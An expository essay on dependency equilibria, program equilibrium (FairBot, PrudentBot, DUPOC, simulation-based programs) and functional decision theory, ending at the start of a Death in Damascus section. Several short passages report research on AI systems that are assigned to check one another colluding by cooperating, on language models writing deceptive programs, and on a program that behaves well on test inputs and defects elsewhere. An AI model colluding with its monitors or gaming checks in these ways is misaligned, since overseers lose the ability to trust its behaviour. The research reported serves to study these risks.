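Ann cooperates with probability 1 − e − e². Given that she does, Bob cooperates with probability (1 − e − 2e²) / (1 − e − e²), so cooperating is worth twice that to her. She defects with probability e + e². Given that she does, Bob cooperates with probability e² / (e + e²) = e / (1 + e), so defecting is worth (1 + 3e) / (1 + e). As e approaches 0, the value of cooperating approaches 2 and the value of defecting approaches 1. With e = 0.01, the values are 1.9998 and 1.0198. The game is symmetrical, so Bob's calculation is the same, and joint cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

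The same probabilities are not a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of acts from the table and tells Ann to cooperate. She is now almost certain that Bob will cooperate too. If she holds that belief fixed, defecting is worth 2.9998 and cooperating 1.9998, so she defects.

Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium of this game. If each player cooperates with probability e, independently of the other, cooperating is worth 2e and defecting is worth 1 + 2e, so both defect.

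In both cases, let q be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann does, and r the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Ann's expected payoff is 2q if she cooperates and 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r if she defects, so she should cooperate if q − r is greater than one half. With these payoffs, even players who are not copies should cooperate if each believes that their own cooperation raises the probability of the other's by more than 50 percentage points.

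When q − r is exactly one half for both players, each is indifferent between the two acts, and any mixture of them can be an equilibrium. For example, suppose the probability is 3/8 that both cooperate, 3/8 that both defect, and 1/8 for each of the two outcomes in which they act differently. Each act then has an expected payoff of 1.5. Spohn finds a whole family of such equilibria, ranging from certain defection to certain cooperation, and each player's expected payoff rises with the probability that both cooperate.

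He also finds lopsided ones. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: both cooperate, both defect, or Ann alone defects. Ann expects 2 whichever act she chooses, and Bob expects 1 whichever he chooses, so Bob has no reason to change even though Ann does twice as well.

### An abundance of equilibria

*Dependency Equilibria*, a longer paper with the same main title by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, extends the theory to any number of players. They prove that any combination of acts at least as good for every player as a known dependency equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Joint defection is a dependency equilibrium, and joint cooperation is better for both players, so joint cooperation is one too. They conclude that individual rationality never prevents players from reaching a socially desirable outcome.

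They apply this to a small ultimatum game in which a proposer divides $4 either 3 to 1 in his favour or evenly, and a respondent accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. When both choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is an accepted 3-to-1 split. In experiments, people more often offer something close to an even split. An even split is a dependency equilibrium if the proposer thinks the respondent would reject an unfair offer at least a third of the time, because the unfair offer is then worth no more to him than the $2 he gets from an even split.

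The theory also allows very bad outcomes. In the game Hi-Lo, both players get 2 if they both choose "high", 1 if they both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently. If each is sure that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, both acts are worth 0 to her. Neither player then has a reason to change, so they can fail to coordinate every time. The definition doesn't exclude such beliefs, though it is hard to see why anyone would hold them in a game where both players want to match.

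Spohn and colleagues do not say how players should choose among the equilibria. They note that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would be required if rational players had to choose an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everybody. Without some such rule, dependency equilibrium permits both cooperation and defection. An FDT agent who faces an exact copy, however, must cooperate.

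The equilibria are also hard to compute. Finding the Nash equilibria of a two-player game requires only linear equations, but Spohn's definition leads to quadratic ones, and the equations become more complicated with more players. This difficulty has attracted mathematicians. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022), by Portakal and Sturmfels, treats the solutions as a geometric object called the Spohn variety. Portakal and Windisch draw it for a prisoner's dilemma in *Dependency Equilibria* (2024). Every way of dividing probability among the four outcomes is a point in a tetrahedron, and one curve of equilibria runs through it from joint defection to joint cooperation. Their definition is slightly stricter than Spohn's because it requires all of a player's acts to be equally valuable in the limit. The probabilities in the table above do not meet it, but joint cooperation still does, because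 the family of mixed equilibria converges to it.

### Why the choices might be correlated

Correlated choices seem to conflict with the rules of the game, because Ann and Bob choose separately and neither choice influences the other. Game theorists usually infer that each player should treat the other's choice as independent of their own.

Spohn and colleagues call this inference a fallacy. As they do for Newcomb's problem, they appeal to Reichenbach's principle and suggest that Ann's and Bob's choices have a common cause. Each player's beliefs and desires cause her act, and the players can influence each other's beliefs and desires long before the game begins. In the original story, the two prisoners have committed many crimes together, and they keep their shared habits of thought when the police put them in separate cells. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn makes the same point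 by distinguishing actions from decisions. The rules require the players' actions, but not their decisions, to be causally independent.

A follower of CDT would reply that Ann's choice is an intervention, so she should ignore whatever caused it, including anything she shares with Bob. Spohn has the same dispute with other causal theorists over Newcomb's problem, and he gives the same answer here, using reflexive models. In his 2007 paper he adds that the players are free to break the link between them, in which case they defect, or to maintain it, in which case they can rationally cooperate. That concession is awkward for him because if Ann can break the link at the last moment while Bob still cooperates, she gets 3. His argument requires her to settle her decision early enough to have shaped Bob's, and she hasn't settled it if she might still break the link.

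The joint paper describes the common cause with a more abstract model. Each player has a set of possible mental states, and the rules of rationality determine what she does in each. A social pattern is a probability distribution over combinations of the players' states. It is a dependency equilibrium if every state that a player has some chance of being in leads her to an act with the highest conditional expected value.

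The tickle defence is a problem here too. Ann is presumably aware of her own mental state, and if so, she already has all the evidence about Bob that the pattern can give her, so her act adds none. Whatever she believes about Bob, she gets 1 more by defecting. Spohn and colleagues reply that the probabilities describe an outside observer's uncertainty, and that being aware of one's own state is not like receiving information. An outside observer may well predict that both will cooperate, but this does not explain why Ann, who knows more, should choose by the observer's probabilities.

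### What the players must know

Game theorists often justify Nash equilibrium by showing that players will reach it if they know enough about one another. Spohn and colleagues prove a similar result for dependency equilibrium. Suppose that all the players have the same joint probabilities for everyone's choices, that each knows this about the others, and that each knows the others are rational, in the sense of maximising conditional expected utility. Then no player can give any probability to an act that would be a mistake for the person choosing it. Their shared probabilities therefore cover only acts that maximise conditional expected utility, so they form a dependency equilibrium.

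The paper acknowledges that its proof is trivial, but says the corresponding proof for Nash equilibrium is just as trivial. The result puts the two ideas on an equal footing. But the theorem assumes that the players have correlated beliefs and does not explain how they got them.

The authors take a step towards an explanation with a model, adapted from Skyrms, of how people deliberate. Each player starts with tentative probabilities and gradually shifts them towards acts that do better than average. This process may never settle, but if it does, it settles on a dependency equilibrium. Simple versions of the model adjust each player's probabilities separately, which can gradually weaken the correlation, so the authors also try a version that adjusts the probabilities of whole combinations of acts. They suggest that players could acquire correlated beliefs by recording which choices have occurred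 together, and not only what their opponents chose. Ann would learn from such a record to expect a match only if earlier pairs had tended to match.

In 2024, Spohn's list of publications still described the joint paper as submitted to the journal *Theoretical Economics*. Portakal and Windisch cited it as work in progress in a 2025 revision of their own paper, and no journal appears to have published it since.

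### The charge of magical thinking

The economists Brendan Daley and Philipp Sadowski use the term "magical thinking" for the belief that one's own choice will make an opponent choose the same way. They built a formal model of it in 2017 and classify it as a cognitive error. Psychologists have documented a related tendency since the 1970s, when Lee Ross and colleagues described how people overestimate the number of others who would choose as they do.

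Spohn and colleagues answer that the error is to infer causation from correlation, which their players never do. Ann thinks that whatever leads her to cooperate has probably led Bob to cooperate too, not that her cooperation will cause his. This is no more magical thinking than expecting rain after seeing a neighbour carry an umbrella.

The reply shows that Ann need not have a false belief about causes, but not that she should act on the correlation. A follower of CDT will say that cooperating in order to have a cooperative partner is no better than carrying an umbrella to make it rain. The paper does not take sides. It presents game theory based on dependency equilibrium as corresponding to EDT in the way that ordinary game theory corresponds to CDT, and it aims to win over causal theorists with the story about common causes.

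They also think that much of the experimental evidence for other explanations of cooperation would fit theirs equally well. That is plausible, but the evidence supports their explanation only weakly, since none of those experiments tested for dependency equilibria.

### Players who can see through each other

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass also doubt that players' choices are independent. Game theorists normally assume that players are opaque, so that if Ann changes her mind, Bob's choice stays the same. Halpern and Pass's 2018 paper instead models players as "translucent". As Spohn and colleagues explain it, Ann may believe that if she switches acts, her face or posture will reveal the change.

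Suppose Bob plans to cooperate, and Ann thinks that if she switched to defection, he would notice with probability d and defect too. Defecting is then worth 3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d to her and cooperating is worth 2, so she cooperates if d is at least one half. The threshold is the same in the dependency equilibrium, where cooperating must raise the probability of Bob's cooperation by at least one half.

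Ann's reason is different, however. She considers what Bob would do if she switched, and he would respond to a visible sign of her change of mind. A follower of CDT can accept this reasoning, because Ann's change of mind causes the sign. But it gives Ann no reason to cooperate with a copy of herself in a sealed room, where nothing she does can be seen. An FDT agent cooperates in that case.

Halpern and Pass's model is also more complex than Spohn's. Their players have beliefs about what everyone would do after each possible switch, and they commonly believe that the others would still act rationally, whereas Spohn's players need only conditional probabilities.

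### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer changes the rule by which people choose and leaves their beliefs about one another largely unspecified. In his theory of Kantian optimisation, set out in *How We Cooperate* (2019), each person asks which act she would like everybody to take. The approach goes back to Jean-Jacques Laffont, who proposed in 1975 to model people who assume, when maximising their own utility, that everybody behaves as they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann considers only the outcomes in which she and Bob choose alike. She gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so she cooperates.

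An FDT agent facing her copy makes the same comparison because the mismatched outcomes are impossible, whereas Roemer's players make it because they want to do the right thing. He calls cooperation a "quasi-moral norm" that depends largely on what others do. If Bob is a stranger whose reasoning is unrelated to Ann's, FDT gives her no reason to rule out a mismatch, so she defects.

Kantian equilibrium works directly only in games that are roughly symmetrical, since "everybody does the same" means little when the players have different options. Roemer offers ways to loosen this restriction. Spohn and colleagues argue that Kantian equilibria are a special case of dependency equilibria, which apply to games whether or not they are symmetrical and are based on each player's own interests. Philosophers had already proposed a simpler version of the idea, the "mirror principle", which also requires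 a symmetrical game. The principle is that two people in the same situation act alike, so they can only both cooperate or both defect.

### Measuring similarity

Oesterheld, who devised the sale of boxes to a causal decision theorist, has also studied this kind of cooperation between machine-learning systems. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), he, Johannes Treutlein and three others study agents that receive a single number measuring how different they are from each other. Each agent submits a policy that specifies whether to cooperate at each value of that number. Earlier researchers had shown that programs can cooperate if they have full access to each other's source code. Such access is often unrealistic, but a rough measure of similarity may be easier to get.

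A small example shows why the number is enough. Suppose each player submits a threshold, the reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds, and each player cooperates if that difference is no greater than their own threshold. If both submit 0, the gap is 0, both cooperate, and each gets 2. If Ann submits anything else, the gap is positive, Bob defects, and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing policy, so both submitting 0 is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between policies.

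Players can still cooperate when their measurements contain errors. Suppose each player's reading exceeds the true gap by a random amount, drawn uniformly and independently from between 0 and 1. If both submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If Ann lowers hers to 0.9, hoping to defect occasionally while Bob keeps cooperating, the gap becomes 0.1, so she defects 20% of the time and Bob defects 10% of the time. Her defections raise her average payoff by 0.2 and Bob's lower it by 0.2, so she still gets 2. If she lowers her threshold to 0.4, she always defects, Bob defects 60% of the time, and she averages only 1.8.

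Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, players who observe how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as players who can read each other's source code. They also trained neural networks to play a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. Networks that started from scratch and adapted to each other learned to defect. Networks cooperated when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents. The proof therefore does not mean that ordinary training will lead to cooperation.

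Cooperation in this setting requires no unusual decision theory. A player's policy affects the number that the other player receives, and so affects how the other player acts. A CDT agent who chooses a policy before the measurement therefore has a causal reason to submit a cooperative one. If Ann could choose her act separately after Bob had received his number, she would defect if she followed CDT. If she followed FDT, she would cooperate provided that the measurement tracked the function that produces her choice.

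### Language models on Newcomb-like questions

Whether artificial agents would cooperate with similar agents without such a measurement depends partly on how they reason about one another. Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues examined this in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024) by questioning language models from several companies. Some questions had an answer that no decision theorist would dispute, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. Others asked the models to make a choice on which theorists disagree.

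The models differed considerably in the options they chose. Those that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to choose the evidentialist options, and each model's tendency was fairly consistent across types of question. The correlation does not show that better reasoning leads to EDT, since more capable models may also have had different training data. EDT and FDT also agree about many of these problems, so the choices do not show which kind of reasoning produced them. A model may also act differently from how it answers. The researchers tested models available in 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

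### What FDT adds and what it lacks

Spohn's players need their choices to be correlated, and Spohn and colleagues allow the correlation to have any cause. Supporters of FDT accept only some causes. Suppose Ann and Bob come from a town where most people defect out of habit, and Ann does not know how strongly the habit has affected her. Her own defection would then be evidence that Bob defects. A high enough correlation of this kind could support cooperation in a dependency equilibrium, but an FDT agent ignores it, as she ignores the one in the smoking lesion problem. She cooperates if she and Bob choose by the same reasoning, which explains why their choices match.

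The explanation matters because players can be wrong about a correlation and never find out. In the equilibrium where both cooperate, Ann cooperates because she believes that Bob would probably defect if she did. Since she never defects, the game can't show her whether this is true. If Bob cooperates with everyone, Ann's belief is false and she loses 1 by acting on it. Spohn's definition still counts the outcome as an equilibrium, since it concerns only what the players believe. A follower of FDT can explain Ann's error by pointing out that Bob's choice doesn't depend on her function.

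Spohn's account has the advantage of covering players who are only partly alike. His conditions determine whether cooperation is an equilibrium for any values of q and r. FDT gives a clear answer in one such case. Suppose Ann has credence s that Bob computes exactly her function, and thinks that otherwise he cooperates with a probability that doesn't depend on what her function returns. Her cooperation then raises the probability that he cooperates by s, so she cooperates if s is greater than one half.

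Real people, and most pairs of artificial agents, are not alike in this all-or-nothing way. Bob may share some of Ann's principles but weigh them differently, or reason as she does until he thinks of a consideration she has missed. To apply FDT, Ann must know how Bob's choice would differ if her function returned "defect", even though his function is different. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general method for determining this when two functions merely resemble each other. Spohn doesn't supply figures for how Bob's choice depends on Ann's either, but he can treat them as ordinary probabilities, which Ann might estimate from experience.

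People interested in theories like FDT have looked for something similar. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a post on an online forum, generalises Nash equilibrium to players who cooperate because they believe they are similar, not because they predict each other. Its author describes the proposal as sketchy and asks whether the concept already exists. The proposal looks very close to the one Spohn published in 2003.

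## Programs that read each other's code

In Spohn's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Ann cooperates because she believes that Bob will probably choose as she does. Computer scientists have studied a version in which she doesn't need this belief. Ann and Bob each write a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves.

The idea of programs that read each other's code grew out of an argument about people. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote J. V. Howard's version. Howard argues that two fully rational players in the same situation will decide alike, just as two good students given the same sum get the same answer, so each should cooperate. His example closely resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the calculators. The economist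 Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also cope with opponents who reason differently. He suggested letting players exchange complete descriptions of themselves before the game, though he still thought cooperation irrational. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the resulting concept, program equilibrium, in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it.

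### Tennenholtz's program

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose Ann and Bob submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium between the people who choose the programs. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

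He also proved a general theorem about which payoffs program equilibria can produce. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because Bob can always defect and Ann then does best by defecting too. He showed that program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that players could get by each choosing an act, or a random mixture of acts, and that give nobody less than her threat point.

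To prove this, Tennenholtz has every player submit the same program. It lists the agreed moves and, for each player, the moves the others use to hold her to her threat point. If all the texts match, every program makes its agreed move. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish her. A similar result holds for repeated games, in which players punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs can punish it within a single game because they read each other before moving.

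The theorem allows many equilibria, some of them lopsided. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, Ann gets 1, plus 2 if Bob cooperates, minus 1 if she cooperates. If she cooperates with probability x and Bob with probability y, she expects 1 + 2y − x and he expects 1 + 2x − y. Suppose the agreed moves are that Bob always cooperates and Ann's program tosses a coin. Ann then expects 2.5 and Bob expects 1. Bob can't gain by deviating, because 1 is his threat point, so this is an equilibrium. Joint defection is also an equilibrium, if both submit programs that always defect. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium the players will reach, a weakness it shares with Spohn's theory.

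Tennenholtz's cooperative program is also fragile. If Bob adds a comment (a line that the computer ignores) to his copy, his program still follows the same rule as Ann's, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. Andrew Critch makes this point in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two people who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it down differently and get 1 each. Ann could list other texts for her program to accept, but she would have to work out in advance which programs to trust.

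### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could work this out for themselves. Yudkowsky was one of the six authors, and the project began at a workshop his institute held in 2013. The obvious method is for Ann's program to run Bob's and see what it does. But if Bob's program does the same, the two programs run each other forever.

They used proofs instead. What a program does with a given input is a mathematical fact that logicians can express as a statement about whole numbers. A program called FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

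It is harder to see what happens when FairBot meets FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so joint cooperation and joint defection both look consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles which one occurs. Löb showed that if the axioms can prove the conditional "if S is provable, then S is true", they can also prove S itself. The axioms can therefore prove the conditional only for statements they already prove, so they cannot establish their own reliability in general. This is surprising because the conditional looks harmless, since one would hope that every provable statement is true.

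Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Ann's. The proof that both cooperate runs as follows:

1. Bob's FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Ann's does, so if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true. The axioms can prove both conditionals because they follow directly from the code.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true.
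3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part.
4. So the axioms can prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove "A and B".
6. Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The result favours cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The argument doesn't depend on how either program is worded, so two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) separates the proof that two FairBots cooperate from the check that they form an equilibrium. If Ann switches to a program that defects against FairBot, Bob's FairBot can't prove that her program cooperates, so it defects and she gets 1.

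FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against unconditional cooperators, and cannot be exploited. The additional proof needs slightly stronger axioms than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. Proving that the search fails means assuming that Peano Arithmetic never proves a falsehood, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove about itself.

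Some readers may feel that PrudentBot takes advantage of trusting opponents. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" responds with the example of a woman who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital but did not, so it has technically "cooperated" with her. Nobody thinks she should repay it by infecting her friends. An FDT agent would agree, since the virus's behaviour does not depend on her decision.

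No program does best against every opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that cooperates with all programs except that one. Barasz and colleagues also stress that their results show only that such cooperation is possible. They assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the computations might be impractically long.

### When giving the benefit of the doubt fails

FairBot can use a proof of any length, which no real computer could do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit each program to proofs of at most k characters. Their program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot with this limit. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default:

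| | If its search fails | Guarantee | Against itself, for large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | Defects | Never cooperates with a defector | Both cooperate |
| **CUPOD** | Cooperates | Never defects against a cooperator | Both defect |

CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC, but two CUPODs get 1 each, while two DUPOCs get 2 each. In the paper's survey of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% guessed that two DUPOCs would defect. They usually reasoned that one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on, until the search reached its length limit. But a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch had proved earlier, shows that there is a fairly short proof that both DUPOCs will cooperate. By the same theorem, two CUPODs can find a short proof that both will defect, so they do.

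CUPOD's choice also depends on its limit on proof length. If it considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues think that these results may apply to institutions, such as companies that read each other's bylaws. They suggest that an institution should adopt DUPOC-like policies before it opens itself to inspection, since two institutions that trust each other only because they lack information may defect once they have it. The theorem, however, requires reasoners that can represent their own chains of reasoning and the resources those chains require. Critch and colleagues expect very general artificial reasoners to meet this condition. A company's staff don't reason this systematically,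 so the advice applies to companies only by analogy.

One of the ten open problems in the paper was what DUPOC does against CUPOD. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. This does not prove that they do, because the part of each program that checks proofs is not mirrored. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) avoids this obstacle with a proof system whose axioms treat the two moves alike. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length.

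DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Because the searches mirror each other, either both succeed or both fail, so the programs make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it defects, while CUPOD cooperates and gets nothing.

Duclaux and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Some other pairings remain unresolved because they depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof fails.

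### Cooperating by simulation

The other repair returns to running the opponent's program. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability e, which prevents the endless loop. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own code and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit this program. Ann's program may run Bob's, which may run Ann's, and so on, but each run has a chance e of cooperating without running the other program. When one does, the run that called it copies that move, as does each earlier run, so both programs always cooperate. The chain contains 1/e runs on average, or 20 if e is 0.05.

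If Ann instead submits a program that always defects, Bob's program cooperates with probability e and otherwise defects because hers does. Her expected payoff is 3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e. If e is below one half, this is less than the 2 she gets by cooperating. When e is 0.05, for example, her expected payoff from defecting is 1.10.

She can't gain by defecting only some of the time either. If her program cooperates with probability c, Bob's cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)c, and her expected payoff is 1 + 2[e + (1 − e)c] − c = 1 + 2e + (1 − 2e)c. When e is below one half, this rises with c and reaches 2 when she always cooperates. A smaller e lowers a defector's expected payoff but makes the chain of simulations longer.

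Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to the previous round. He uses the same method to convert strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that play the game once.

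*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes practical advantages of simulation over proof. A program that simulates its opponent is easy to write and works on opponents whose code is hard to interpret. It also treats two opponents alike if they act alike, so a comment in the code makes no difference. Critch and colleagues argue that searching for proofs need not be slow, since two DUPOCs finish in a fraction of a second if they begin with the proof that both cooperate. This speed depends on the programmers already knowing which proof to try.

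With more than two players, simulation may never end. If Ann's program simulates Bob's and Carol's, each with probability 1 − e, it starts 2 − 2e new simulations on average, and so does each of those. When e is below one half, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end, which Cooper and colleagues call a "hydra".

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer examine games whose players can simulate one another. According to Cooper and colleagues, Conitzer and Oesterheld observe in their research agenda, *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), that game theorists developed concepts such as Nash equilibrium without mutual transparency in mind. These concepts may therefore be less relevant to artificial agents that can read each other's source code.

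### Partial access, neural networks and language models

Real software agents rarely have full access to each other's code, and many are neural networks whose behaviour depends on very many numerical parameters. Recent work covers kinds of partial or unfamiliar access other than Oesterheld and colleagues' measure of similarity.

Duclaux and colleagues give each program only a probabilistic belief about which program it faces. They simulated eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in populations where the programs that earned more became more common. They also varied transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes.

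In one test, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure of facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was joint defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The small collection of programs may partly explain why the jump was so sharp, and some of the outcomes depend on an assumption about the unsolved pairings. Duclaux and colleagues don't see the cooperation as good news, because they have in mind AI systems that people assign to check one another, which would be colluding if they cooperated.

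In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), the players choose numbers instead of code. In the simplest version, Ann's probability of cooperating rises with her own number and with Bob's, which counts γ times as much, and the same rule applies to Bob. Each player repeatedly adjusts their number in whichever direction raises their own payoff. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and starting from even odds, the players move towards cooperation if γ is above one half and towards defection if it is below. The threshold is one half because a small increase in Ann's number lowers her payoff by 1 for each unit it adds to her own probability of cooperating, and raises it by 2 for each unit it adds to Bob's.

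The threshold determines only the initial direction. When neural networks also learned how strongly to respond to each other, they came to cooperate if they started above the threshold, but did not reliably do so if they started with no such response. Todorov and colleagues assume that each player has full access to the other's parameters.

Language models can play the original kind of game because they can write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict what such programs will do, and had models submit programs to play in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the programs were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive. Models that can read each other's code therefore won't necessarily write programs like FairBot.

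### Which program a causal theorist would submit

CDT can also lead Ann to choose a program that cooperates conditionally, because her choice determines what Bob's program reads and so causally affects Bob's move. If Bob has submitted FairBot, Ann gets 2 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting a program that always defects, so a CDT agent would submit FairBot.

She may not know what Bob has submitted, but FairBot is fairly safe because it never gets less than 1, the most that any program can guarantee. Suppose she thinks that Bob has submitted FairBot, an unconditional cooperator or a constant defector. Submitting FairBot instead of a constant defector gets her 1 more against FairBot, 1 less against the cooperator and the same against the defector. She should therefore submit FairBot if she thinks Bob is more likely to have submitted FairBot than an unconditional cooperator.

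Economists study similar commitments without any new theory of rational choice. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions program equilibrium alongside legal contracts, in which each party's commitment to honour the agreement depends on the other's. It also mentions shops that promise to match their competitors' prices, which can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

The CDT agent's reasoning applies only to the choice of a program. Suppose Ann's program were itself a CDT agent that decided what to do after receiving Bob's code. It would treat Bob's move as something it could not affect, and defect. Bob's FairBot would find no proof that Ann's program cooperates, so it would also defect. A CDT agent who chooses a program to play against FairBot will therefore not choose one that follows CDT. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to take one box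 if the agent can do so before the prediction, but taking both boxes if the agent chooses in front of them.

FDT also helps explain how players avoid joint defection, a question that program equilibrium doesn't answer. To test whether a pair of programs is stable, Ann imagines changing her program while Bob's stays the same. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends the argument about the two students to games in which the players have different options. It notes that program equilibrium doesn't require the programs to still match if a player had chosen differently. Two programs that always defect are therefore stable, and a CDT agent who expects Bob to submit one can't get more than 1. An FDT agent playing her exact copy compares only pairs of identical programs, so she rejects the pair that always defects.

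The proof-based programs come closest to FDT in the way their moves depend on each other. Two FairBots' moves both follow from one theorem about the two programs, without any communication while they run, as the calculators' answers follow from one fact about arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues call the exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem, and say philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. However, the programs can prove things about each other only because each has received the other's code, and a CDT agent can take this exchange into account when she chooses which program to submit.

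Another of Critch and colleagues' programs is relevant to FDT's difficulty with counterpossibles. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It achieves mutual cooperation with a copy of itself and with DUPOC. Like the question an FDT agent asks, the conditional is about the program's own output.

If the program could prove that it was going to defect, it could also prove this conditional, because anything follows from a falsehood. But proving the conditional would make it cooperate, so it can never prove that it will defect, as long as its axioms are reliable. This solves the problem for one program and one conditional. An FDT agent needs something more general to work out what would follow from each of several outputs.

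### When nobody can read the code

The causal argument for submitting FairBot fails if Bob's program can't detect what Ann has submitted. For example, if Bob can see only how Ann's program behaves on a set of test inputs, she can submit one that behaves well on those and defects on all others. Suppose that each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but makes whatever move she likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if the players do not choose their programs at random, program equilibria can then produce only the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is joint defection.

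FDT gives different advice in some of these cases. Suppose Ann's and Bob's programs run on sealed computers and neither receives the other's code. Each has only reliable information that the other is an exact copy of it. If the programs are FairBots, each can use its own code in place of the other's and find the usual proof, so both cooperate. But Ann no longer has a causal reason to submit FairBot. If she secretly substituted a program that always defects, Bob's FairBot would still rely on the information that it faced a copy, so it would cooperate and she would get 3.

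A CDT agent therefore replaces FairBot with a defector, and if Bob is a CDT agent too, both get 1. An FDT agent asks whether Bob's choice depends on the same function as hers. If it does, he will switch to a defector whenever she does, so she keeps FairBot and each gets 2. If Bob chose his program by unrelated reasoning, she switches to a defector, as the CDT agent does.

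## Agents as implementations of a mathematical function

An FDT agent who keeps FairBot thinks of her decision as the output of a function that may also determine Bob's. Benjamin Levinstein, an academic philosopher, accepts this picture rather than reaching some of FDT's advice by another route. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, he and Soares describe an agent as one instance of a decision algorithm that other people or machines could also carry out. The two argue for FDT mainly from cases where they expect almost everyone to find CDT's advice wrong, because philosophers' intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided.

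### Death in Damascus

The title comes from a case by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. He chose yesterday where he will wait, cannot change his mind, and predicts perfectly. Surviving is worth $1,000 to her.

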